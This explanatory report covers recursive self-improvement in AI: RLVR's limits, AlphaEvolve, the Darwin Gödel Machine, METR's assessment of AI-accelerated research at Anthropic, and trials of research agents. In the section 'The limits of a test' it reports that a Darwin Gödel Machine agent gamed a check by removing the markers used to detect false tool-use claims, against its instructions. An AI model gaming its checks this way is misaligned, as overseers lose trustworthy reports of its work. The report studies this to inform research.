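Suppose training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 10 to 90 per cent, but lowers it on another from 1 per cent to zero. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 5.5 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts at each problem, the average chance of solving it at least once falls from 96 to 50 per cent, because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

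Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The table shows the percentage of competition mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved as training went on.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
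| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On new problems, most of the improvement came in the first 150 steps. The next 300 steps added 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones.

With enough attempts, a model might reach the right final number by luck. To test this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest school mathematics problems that each model had solved. The starting model had at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. In a 30-problem competition, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not.

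Yue and colleagues also explain why Go might be different. A Go player has at most a few hundred moves to choose from, so a program can start at random and still find good ones. A language model chooses among many thousands of word fragments at every step, and random text almost never solves a problem, so it has to start from its pretraining. Pretraining makes sensible answers more likely, but it also makes unusual answers that might work better less likely. Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, did extend what a model could solve.

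Later studies have found both gains and losses. Researchers on Nvidia's ProRL project argued in 2025 that training for much longer on more varied tasks can teach a model to solve problems that it previously failed at every attempt. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that, across a range of RLVR models, more problems lost a correct solution than gained one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the familiar trade-off in the newer Qwen3-14B, whose success rate rose by 2.1 percentage points with one attempt but fell from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent with 64 attempts.

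However, a total can hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows only the problems that the starting model failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, while a growing number of others stopped being solvable. When training used only problems that the model had failed eight times out of eight, the trained model scored higher than the starting model at 256 attempts on difficult tests. This suggests that the losses come partly from continuing to train on problems the model can already solve, which developers can avoid.

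The disagreement is also partly about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR improves the small steps from which a model builds longer solutions. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90 per cent per step, it succeeds about 35 per cent of the time. The model can now solve a problem it almost always failed before, although it has only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

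Experiments on combining skills give this idea some support:

- *Composition-RL* (2026) trains models on pairs of linked problems and tests them on chains of three. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.7 per cent, compared with 46.4 per cent after ordinary RLVR.
- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Trained models could use arrangements of steps that had not appeared in training, though some kinds remained difficult.
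- *OMEGA* (2025) is less encouraging. Its models did well on the separate skills they had practised but often failed to combine them, and when a problem needed a new strategy, their accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, concludes that RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability. This seems to be the best reading of the evidence. For self-improvement to continue, each round of training would have to extend that limit far enough to give the next round new problems to learn from. In standard training, losses in the range of problems a model can solve have so far tended to cancel the gains.

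A higher success rate is still valuable in research. A model that needs 256 attempts is useful if each attempt takes a second to check, but not if each one takes a week on a thousand chips. Raising its success rate on the first attempt could speed up AI research considerably, even if the model learned nothing new by Yue and colleagues' standard.

### Systems that improve code

Other systems use a language model to improve programs without changing the model's weights. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, a person supplies a description of the problem, a first program and an evaluator that scores new programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a language model then changes some of the better programs found so far. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that only correct programs with high scores go back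 into the collection. The system also keeps some variety in the collection so that one early success doesn't displace all the other programs.

Google has used AlphaEvolve on several parts of its computing, including data-centre scheduling and the matrix multiplications that take up much of AI training. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one important multiplication routine for Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the routine took up only about 5 per cent of training time, so even eliminating it would save no more than that. It would take 69 successive cuts of 1 per cent to halve the training time.

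Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's programs, so an AI system did help to produce its successors, but this feedback loop is so far weak. The language model improved a piece of training code, not itself. The faster code makes the next Gemini cheaper to train but no better at finding further speedups. AlphaEvolve itself improves only if Google uses the savings to train a better model.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to improving itself. It started with a simple coding agent, a language model with code that lets it read and edit files and run commands. In each of 80 rounds, an agent studied the record of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The researchers tested the new agent on programming tasks and kept it in an archive if it could still edit code. Any agent in the archive could become the parent of another, though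 those with high scores and few descendants had the best chance.

On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had started making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

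In this system, the code being improved also made the improvements. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested whether this mattered by running a version in which the original agent made all the changes. That version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. Because the two versions differed in which agent made the changes, the comparison is some of the most direct evidence that a system's improvements can help it produce further ones.

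However, the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents stayed fixed. The model strongly affected the finished agent's score, which rose to 59.5 per cent when the researchers ran its code with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The original agent scored only 19.0 per cent with that model. The agent could not make this upgrade itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that future versions could update the model by rewriting their own training scripts, but that would cost far more than the original run, which already took about two weeks.

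Some later systems can change parts that earlier ones kept fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, is much simpler. According to the website Garry's List, a person writes instructions in a text file, and an AI agent edits about 630 lines of code for training a small language model. The agent trains the model for exactly five minutes, checks the model's score, keeps or discards the change, and tries again. On one chip, it can do about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

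In autoresearch, an agent runs experiments to improve a small model, but that model never replaces the agent, so the same agent runs the first experiment and the hundredth. Autoresearch does show that an automated research loop needs little equipment when the test is quick. In Fortune (2026), Karpathy says that a swarm of agents could improve any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that has a more efficient substitute, such as training a smaller network.

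### The limits of a test

A fixed test limits what a system can learn. AlphaGo Zero could get better only at Go, and an agent that solved every task in SWE-bench could learn nothing more from it. Letting the system write new problems helps, but running code in Python can confirm only that an answer is right, not that the problem was worth solving. Absolute Zero's reward is higher for difficult problems, whether or not the system learns anything useful from them.

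Reward hacking is still possible with an outside check. In another experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a high score by removing the markers that the check used to detect these claims, although its instructions forbade this. A check that runs code is harder to exploit than a reward model, as Zhao and colleagues argue, but only if the system can't change the test.

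Designing good tests can take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. They often learned what they should have asked for only after seeing the first results. People remain part of the improvement loop until AI systems can do this work too.

The most important questions in AI research take a long time to test. Autoresearch runs 100 experiments in a night because each takes five minutes. If the only reliable test were a three-month training run, 100 of them in succession would take 25 years. Small experiments can replace large ones only when their results hold at larger scale, and how often they do is still unknown. Some judgements, such as which line of research will matter in five years, can't be tested until then.

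### RLAIF with an outside check

If all the scores come from a proof checker or a program run rather than an AI judge, the method is RLVR, even when the model writes every problem itself. Absolute Zero is scored this way, so it is not an example of RLAIF, although both use AI-generated data.

A developer could also combine the two, for example with

reward = *w* × judge's score + (1 − *w*) × test result

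A programming model might earn part of its reward for code that passes the tests and part for code that a judge finds clear. Whether this counts as RLAIF depends on the definition, but an experiment can determine which signal produces the improvement. Developers would train three copies of the model, one with both signals, one with the judge alone and one with the tests alone. If the gains continue without the judge and stop without the tests, the tests are producing them. If the gains continue only with both signals, the model needs the combination to keep improving.

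The judge could be most useful where tests are expensive. Suppose a model proposes 100 changes to a training method, of which 10 would work, and a judge accepts 60 per cent of the good proposals and 20 per cent of the bad ones. The laboratory then runs 24 experiments and finds six improvements, a success rate of one in four instead of the one in ten it would get without the judge. Unlike a closed loop, the laboratory can also train a better judge for the next round, because the experiments show which proposals the judge was wrong to accept.

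If such a system kept improving, it could still be true that RLAIF fails when a model judges itself. But that claim would have little bearing on what AI companies could achieve, since they are free to add experiments to RLAIF. Anyone who predicts that RLAIF will lead to recursive self-improvement, and expects it to have tests or experimental results to learn from, is making a prediction about RLAIF combined with those outside checks.

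## Does AI that does AI research already improve itself?

AI probably already improves itself at Anthropic, although people still direct the work. In November 2026, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. That fits the definition of recursive self-improvement used here, which requires only that an AI system help. When researchers gave AI agents an open research question to answer on their own, the agents did all the programming but wrote papers that experts rejected.

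### Improvement through research work

A model can also improve its successor by doing an AI lab's work, such as writing code and running experiments. This doesn't rely on any one training loop, and the successor might even learn by a method the model devised.

Suppose a model writes a new filter to remove poor text from training data, trains one small model with the filter and one without it, and finds that the filter helps. Engineers then use the filter to train the next large model. If that model is better at programming and at interpreting experiments, it can find the next improvement sooner. The laboratory can change methods whenever one stops working, so a limit on RLAIF doesn't limit the whole process. The experiments also test the model's ideas against something other than its own judgment.

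Anthropic describes its work as moving in stages towards self-improving AI. At first its staff wrote everything themselves, and from 2023 they copied short pieces of code from chatbots. Agents later began editing whole files, and they can now run code and hand hours of work to other agents. In the final stage, "closing the loop", agents would build and train models themselves.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

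METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its report on 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the AI blogger thezvi, quotes the list of what METR could examine, which included test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Two Anthropic employees spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data for the project, and the company withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

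The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also includes tests that are not public. According to thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. In its standard form,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the task's difficulty, and *a* sets how quickly success becomes more likely as ability rises. A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The method puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. thezvi's later post *Fable and Mythos 5.2* equates a gain of five AECI points with roughly a doubling of the chance of success on a given task. In the formula, the odds would double, so a success rate of 20 per cent would become 33,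 and 50 would become 67.

Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement is that the pace of progress is around twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Much of the evidence comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October respectively. The public models alone could suggest one large jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at the old rate. With the unreleased models included, a lasting change of pace looks more likely. Their inclusion also explains why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that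 Anthropic had given in the system card for Haiku 5.5, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks.

METR attributes about 80 per cent of the present acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considers that number very uncertain. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the rise to 1.9 times the old pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and found the staff interviews and surveys consistent with AI use having doubled the pace. Together, these findings are weaker evidence than an experiment that gave some teams less AI help than others.

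METR also thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. This fits Anthropic's April 2026 account of Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the company's earlier trend. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from AI. AI's contribution has probably grown quickly, since it may have been small in the work behind Mythos Preview but accounted for most of the acceleration by October.

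The gain came mainly from AI assisting people. Staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions mattered less, though METR saw signs that such contributions would soon play a larger role. According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

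METR looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress within 12 months, including shortages of new algorithms, data, and computing power for training or experiments, and found no evidence of significant ones. If that is right, the scarcity of chips for experiments, which economists consider likely to slow self-improvement, is not yet holding Anthropic back much. But METR isn't confident in this finding, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

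Outsiders can't check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. McCandlish said that details of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. According to METR's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the summary, METR could publish its overall conclusions freely. But much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

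The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, whose results are relatively easy to check. If Anthropic's models improved twice as fast at such tasks but no faster at choosing what to study, the index would overstate their progress as researchers. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. On the other hand, METR could be underestimating future progress, since automating more research tasks might speed it up further.

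### The companies' own measures

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied standard economic models to this figure and found in every model that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

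The effect of extra code on research output depends heavily on how important code is to the research. As a simple model, suppose output is proportional to the amount of code raised to a power *s*, with everything else unchanged. Eight times as much code then gives 2.8 times the output if *s* is 1/2, 2 times if *s* is 1/3, and 1.5 times if *s* is 1/5.

Anthropic's own estimate that summer was lower. According to Benzinga (2026), the company's August Risk Report describes its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic had become less confident in that assessment because its models were reaching the top scores on its most concrete tests, which could no longer measure improvement beyond that point. Kwa's figure could still be right, since he estimated the output of individual researchers. Doubling that output might not double the company's progress if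 researchers share a limited supply of chips.

Staff report much higher numbers in surveys. In informal polls in October, employees who used the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

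METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of surveys in a May review of the company's February Risk Report. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its case on the risks of automated research. The survey was small and its questions were not detailed enough. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Anthropic also tests how well its models could substitute for its own researchers. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, gives scores of 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview, 50.3 per cent for the later Mythos 5 and 62.8 per cent for Model 2. This test measures something closer to the skill that recursive self-improvement needs than a general index does, although the lower score for Mythos 5 shows that a newer model doesn't always do better.

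In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page system card doesn't mention this contribution. A smaller model isn't necessarily better than the one that helped train it, though the same help could be useful in training a larger model.

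OpenAI has also published the perplexity of its base models over time, according to thezvi, in *AI #197*, and suggested the figure as a way to track AI progress. A base model is one that has had only its pretraining, and perplexity measures how uncertain it is about the next piece of text:

perplexity = 2^(cross-entropy in bits)

A model with a cross-entropy of 3 bits has a perplexity of 8, meaning it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. Perplexity can show whether pretraining is improving faster than before, but not how much of the improvement came from AI. Measuring AI's contribution would require the kind of internal records that METR examined at Anthropic.

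### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company takes as its models become more capable. One threshold, for AI research, is reached if AI either fully automates the company's research or doubles the pace of progress. In November, Anthropic gave two answers on consecutive days about whether it had reached this threshold.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In the model's system card, as thezvi relates, Anthropic says it believes that using the model internally does not double the pace of its research. On 10 November, the company amended the prospectus for its planned share sale. The new version discloses that Anthropic has determined that it has met the threshold.

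These statements don't formally conflict, because the policy applies when Anthropic would "observe or expect" the specified acceleration. The company based its determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The determination is therefore a forecast by people with access to the internal data, rather than a measurement showing that AI has already doubled the pace.

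Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the company has already passed the threshold. According to thezvi, the numbers in the system card are enough to show that Anthropic can't rule this out. The card estimates progress at 1.88 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 refits of the trend gave 2 or more.

However, those fits include progress from every cause, while Anthropic's statement in the card is about the effect of using its model. If AI causes 80 per cent of the acceleration, total progress would have to reach 2.25 times the earlier rate, near the top of the interval, before AI alone had doubled it. But the scores come from models that earlier and weaker systems helped to build, so they can't measure how much Mythos 5.2 itself will speed up research.

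Full automation is further off. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR thought even this version probably couldn't fully automate Anthropic's AI research.

Anthropic has reasons both to understate and to overstate its progress. Reaching the threshold brings extra obligations, but investors may welcome faster progress, and the company hoped the share sale would raise up to $64.4 billion for itself and existing shareholders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the original prospectus as making "closing the loop" the core of the business plan. METR's assessment is more independent, although it relies on data Anthropic supplied.

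On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a second part to his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary critical of the essay, Amodei wrote that AI can't yet build its successor without human involvement but may be able to soon. He called building one this way "dangerous and ill-advised" for any AI company. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using each new model that advances the frontier in research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

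The length of the wait matters because models 2, 3 and 4 finished training roughly one to two months apart. A two-week wait would delay each model's contribution only slightly, but with a wait of 60 to 90 days, the newest model available for research would usually be one or two generations behind.

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January to improve security and alignment. If its models' scores rise more slowly in 2027, the cause could be deliberate delays rather than diminishing returns.

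### Research without a score

METR's index can't measure how well AI handles research questions that have no answer key. Kirgis and colleagues tested this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so an AI agent couldn't look up the findings. They gave the agent each paper's central question. One of the paper's authors, who had already spent months on that question, graded the answer as a conference reviewer would.

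One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data in a table differ from the data a model expects. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, additional money for chips, and full web access.

The AI systems did all the engineering, surveying the literature, repairing crashing machines, running hundreds of experiments and writing complete papers. But the first paper scored 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the second scored 1, a "strong reject". Before the experiment, twelve collaborators' median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30 per cent.

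The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own. Their work went wrong when early results were disappointing. On the personas question, the agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. On the other question, the agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work, which the grader called "a huge leap". Neither agent started over with a different approach, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

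The agents could also get AI reviews of their drafts. A separate agent that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance and noticed many of the problems the human graders later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to a lenient outside tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

This looks like a generation-verification gap, since the AI reviewers recognised weaknesses that the agents couldn't fix. A reliable AI reviewer could be very useful for training better researchers. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers were judging quality or would have rejected any paper.

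To check whether the agents' software was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own system for running agents. This agent found a real dataset, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial changes to data. It spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly. Its paper made no new contribution either.

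Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the answers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They couldn't test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

Newer models may do better. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 solves a clear majority of the tasks in an internal benchmark. Each task represents about a month of unpublished academic work, which is much more than fixing code. Still, a benchmark needs a rule for scoring answers, so a high score doesn't show that the model would abandon a failing idea or notice that a result isn't worth publishing.

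METR's findings are compatible with those of Kirgis and colleagues, because a laboratory can work much faster when AI does the engineering, even if people still choose the questions and judge the results. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that faster AI progress may not require fully automating open-ended research, and that they don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories is open-ended.

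### Research with a measurable target

Agents do much better when a program can score each attempt. Kirgis and colleagues describe an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which agents worked in parallel to find better ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. Alignment researchers study this problem because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents could judge each idea by how well the trained model performed, and Wen and colleagues report that the agents improved on human results in a limited comparison.

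Agents run by the company Prime Intellect also beat the human baseline in training NanoGPT, the small model on which METR's agents had stalled. In both experiments, people had already chosen the problem and the measure of success, so the agents didn't have to decide whether a question was interesting or what evidence would answer it.

The same difference appears when AI tries to improve the tools that AI agents use. In a project called AIDE2, an automated process changes an experiment-running agent's tools and instructions, tests each change on separate benchmarks, and keeps the ones that score better. Kirgis and colleagues took a less structured approach, giving Claude Fable 5 the records of their pilot runs and asking it to fix the agents' software. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none seemed to solve the main problems.

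Progress may therefore depend on how much of AI research a laboratory can turn into tasks with a score. Training efficiency is easier to score than a model's judgement about which project to start.

### How strong is the self-improvement?

The evidence clearly supports the claim that an AI system has helped produce a better version of itself. It also supports the claim that this has happened repeatedly, at least over the several generations that Anthropic trained in 2026. AI contributed throughout, and METR found that its contribution grew. People were also involved in every generation, so this is evidence of repeated improvement by people and AI together.

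METR's results make it likely, though less certain, that each improvement speeds up the next. Anthropic's models became better assistants, its progress accelerated, and METR attributes most of that acceleration to AI. The alternative is that METR's estimate of AI's share is badly wrong, which is possible because much of it depends on interviews and evidence that outsiders can't see.

However, progress can speed up even if each gain takes more effort. If Anthropic used ten times as much AI labour to progress twice as fast, each unit of progress would take five times as much AI labour. METR's figure therefore doesn't show whether *r* is above 1, or whether Naam is right that the loop is still far too weak to sustain itself.

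Nor does it show that progress is still accelerating. The Mythos 5.2 system card describes an AECI trend that follows one straight line and then a steeper one, which means progress became faster but then held a steady rate. If a loop's gains grew every round, the line would keep curving upwards. Anthropic's estimate rose from 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card to 1.88 in the Mythos 5.2 card, but the earlier figure is within the later one's margin of error.

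These measurements could not show that growth is unbounded. METR looked for bottlenecks only over the next 12 months, and even that part of its assessment was tentative.

Some forecasters expect people's role to shrink quickly. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. For that to happen, AI would have to choose research questions and decide when to abandon a failing approach. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did worst at these parts of research, and the AECI may not measure them.

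## What does the failure of one method show about the rest?

The failure of one method is evidence against another only to the extent that they share the cause of the failure. Models that judge themselves stall largely because nothing outside the loop corrects their errors. Their failure is strong evidence that other closed loops will stall, but much weaker evidence about AI systems that run experiments. Published arguments often rely on broader inferences, such as that recursive self-improvement will not happen because one loop stalls, or that a particular method will achieve it because self-improvement is possible.

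### Shared causes

This rule is easiest to apply when researchers know why a method failed. R-Zero's trouble with unreliable majority votes is likely to affect any method that takes its answers from a vote, but not Absolute Zero, which gets its answers by running Python. If AI research itself gets harder, however, that affects every method. Naam's doubts are of this broader kind because they concern the strength of the whole feedback loop. But he accepts that AI already helps improve itself, and argues only against a runaway explosion.

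The post *recursive self improvement is three different things* distinguishes between improving the software around a model, improving AI research, and improving minds. It describes the bottlenecks in the first as mostly engineering and integration. If a project stalls for those reasons, we learn little about whether an AI system could invent a better way to train models.

Often nobody knows why a method failed. The cause might be something that affects every method, so an unexplained failure is some evidence against all of them. The strength of that evidence depends on what people believed beforehand.

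### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance that some barrier defeats every method. If there is no barrier, each method has a 20 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. These numbers are invented. Before any tests, a given method has a 14 per cent chance of working (0.7 × 0.2).

With a barrier, failure is certain. Without one, a method still fails 80 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a barrier after *n* independent failures is

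P(barrier) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8ⁿ)

One failure raises it from 30 to about 35 per cent, and five raise it to about 57 per cent.

Now suppose all five methods were closed loops. If there is no barrier, the forecaster thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the lack of an outside check defeats all of them. If it doesn't, each has an 80 per cent chance of working. Each method therefore still has a 20 per cent chance of working if there is no barrier, but the methods now tend to fail together.

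| Failures so far | Barrier, if failures are independent | Barrier, if all were closed loops | New method with an outside check works, if failures are independent | The same, if all were closed loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 14% | 14% |
| 1 | 35% | 35% | 13% | 13% |
| 5 | 57% | 36% | 9% | 13% |
| 10 | 80% | 36% | 4% | 13% |

After five failed closed loops, the forecaster is more than 99.9 per cent sure that closed loops don't work, but the probability of a general barrier has barely changed since the first failure. Another thousand failures of the same kind would leave it at 36 per cent. If researchers then confirmed that the missing check would have stopped all five loops even without a barrier, the probability would return to 30 per cent, because the missing check would be enough to explain the failures. This assumes that a missing check is equally likely to be fatal whether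 or not a barrier exists.

Even several failed experiments can also be weak evidence of a barrier if each was unlikely to succeed anyway. If each method had only a 2 per cent chance of working without a barrier, five independent failures would raise the probability of a barrier from 30 to 32 per cent. Many of the published self-training runs used small models, which had little chance of improving for long.

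A single real success has a much larger effect, because it reduces the probability of a barrier to zero. But reports of success can be wrong. If 5 per cent of failed methods look like successes, one reported success leaves the probability of a barrier at about 8 per cent. What counts as a success also depends on the definition of recursive self-improvement. If METR is right about Anthropic, the company's progress may already count under a definition that allows people to help, but not under one that requires full automation.

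The example also shows that someone can be confident that recursive self-improvement is achievable and still expect RLAIF to fail. Suppose the forecaster learns for certain that there is no barrier. Each of the ten independent methods still has only a 20 per cent chance of working, but the chance that at least one works is 89 per cent.

One method's success, like its failure, is evidence about another method only to the extent that the two share what caused it. AlphaGo Zero kept improving because the rules of Go determined who had won each game. A language model that grades its own essays has no such rules to determine which essay is better, so AlphaGo Zero's success is little reason to expect that the model will keep improving.

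### The "not near" in a title

Zenil and colleagues argue that a loop in which a model learns to match its own outputs has no built-in way to improve. They call this thesis "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem". It supports a claim about closed loops as a method, although the paper's subtitle, *Self-improvement and Singularity Are Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis*, could be read on its own as a forecast about AI in general.

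The title limits its claim to AI without symbolic model synthesis, by which Zenil and colleagues mean building and testing explicit models, such as programs, equations or causal accounts. They count neural networks that do this. They name Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra as examples of a move towards such methods, though they consider these systems still limited. If leading developers are already adding such methods, the argument gives little reason to think that self-improvement is far off. They also state that they derive no date or probability, so "not near" has no support as a forecast.

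One of their experiments shows how to test whether a failure is specific to one method. A learner tried to work out the hidden program behind a sequence, revising its answer over 14 rounds. The researchers compared three sources of evidence.

| Source of evidence | Final accuracy | Found the exact program |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's own outputs | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| An outside check on random queries | 99.0% | 87.5% |
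| An outside check on queries the learner chose | 100% | 100% |

In all three versions, the learner fit all the evidence it had accepted, so its consistency did not show whether it was improving. The task was tiny compared with AI research, but the result is what we would expect if the closed loop caused the failure. It is hard to reconcile with a barrier that stops every kind of repeated improvement.

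The best defence of the title is that it answers people who expect a Singularity because AI models can now generate their own training data. Pointing out a missing step in that inference is enough to rebut it. Zenil and colleagues also say that a system would refute them if it kept making externally confirmed discoveries in changing fields while only matching its own outputs, with no model-building or independent evaluation.

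### What is the "self"?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the term refers to. He compares a fully enclosed system to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound breaks down into noise. To avoid this, he argues, a system needs varied input. Providing it is "not an impossible task", he says, but it is very different from running many copies of one model on tasks that a computer can grade. This too is a claim about particular methods, namely closed loops and groups of identical agents.

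Whether a loop is closed depends on what counts as the self. A proof checker is outside the self if the self is a single model, and inside it if the self is an entire laboratory. In both cases, the checker's results don't depend on the model's opinion, and that independence is what matters for improvement.

Salvaggio extends the microphone comparison to Kirgis and colleagues' research agents, whose papers the expert graders rejected. But those agents were not in a closed loop, because they had web access and ran hundreds of experiments. They used this outside evidence badly. Adding a check could fix a closed loop, whereas these agents needed better judgement about what their results meant. The two failures have different causes, so neither is evidence that the other is more widespread.

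Salvaggio anticipates the objection that the agents' failure concerns existing models, which nobody claims can already improve themselves recursively. He could best reply that later models could be just as poor at open-ended research if developers keep training them mostly on tasks with checkable answers. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about training, and developers could change their approach. The researchers' own summary of the study has the more careful title *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

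Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026) contains a bigger leap from one method to the rest. An AI system called A-Evolve-Training had modestly improved a 30-billion-parameter language model over four rounds. Peter Bentley, who studies digital biology at University College London, doubted that this kind of work could lead to recursive self-improvement. He then called the general idea of AIs generating better and better AIs by themselves "nonsense".

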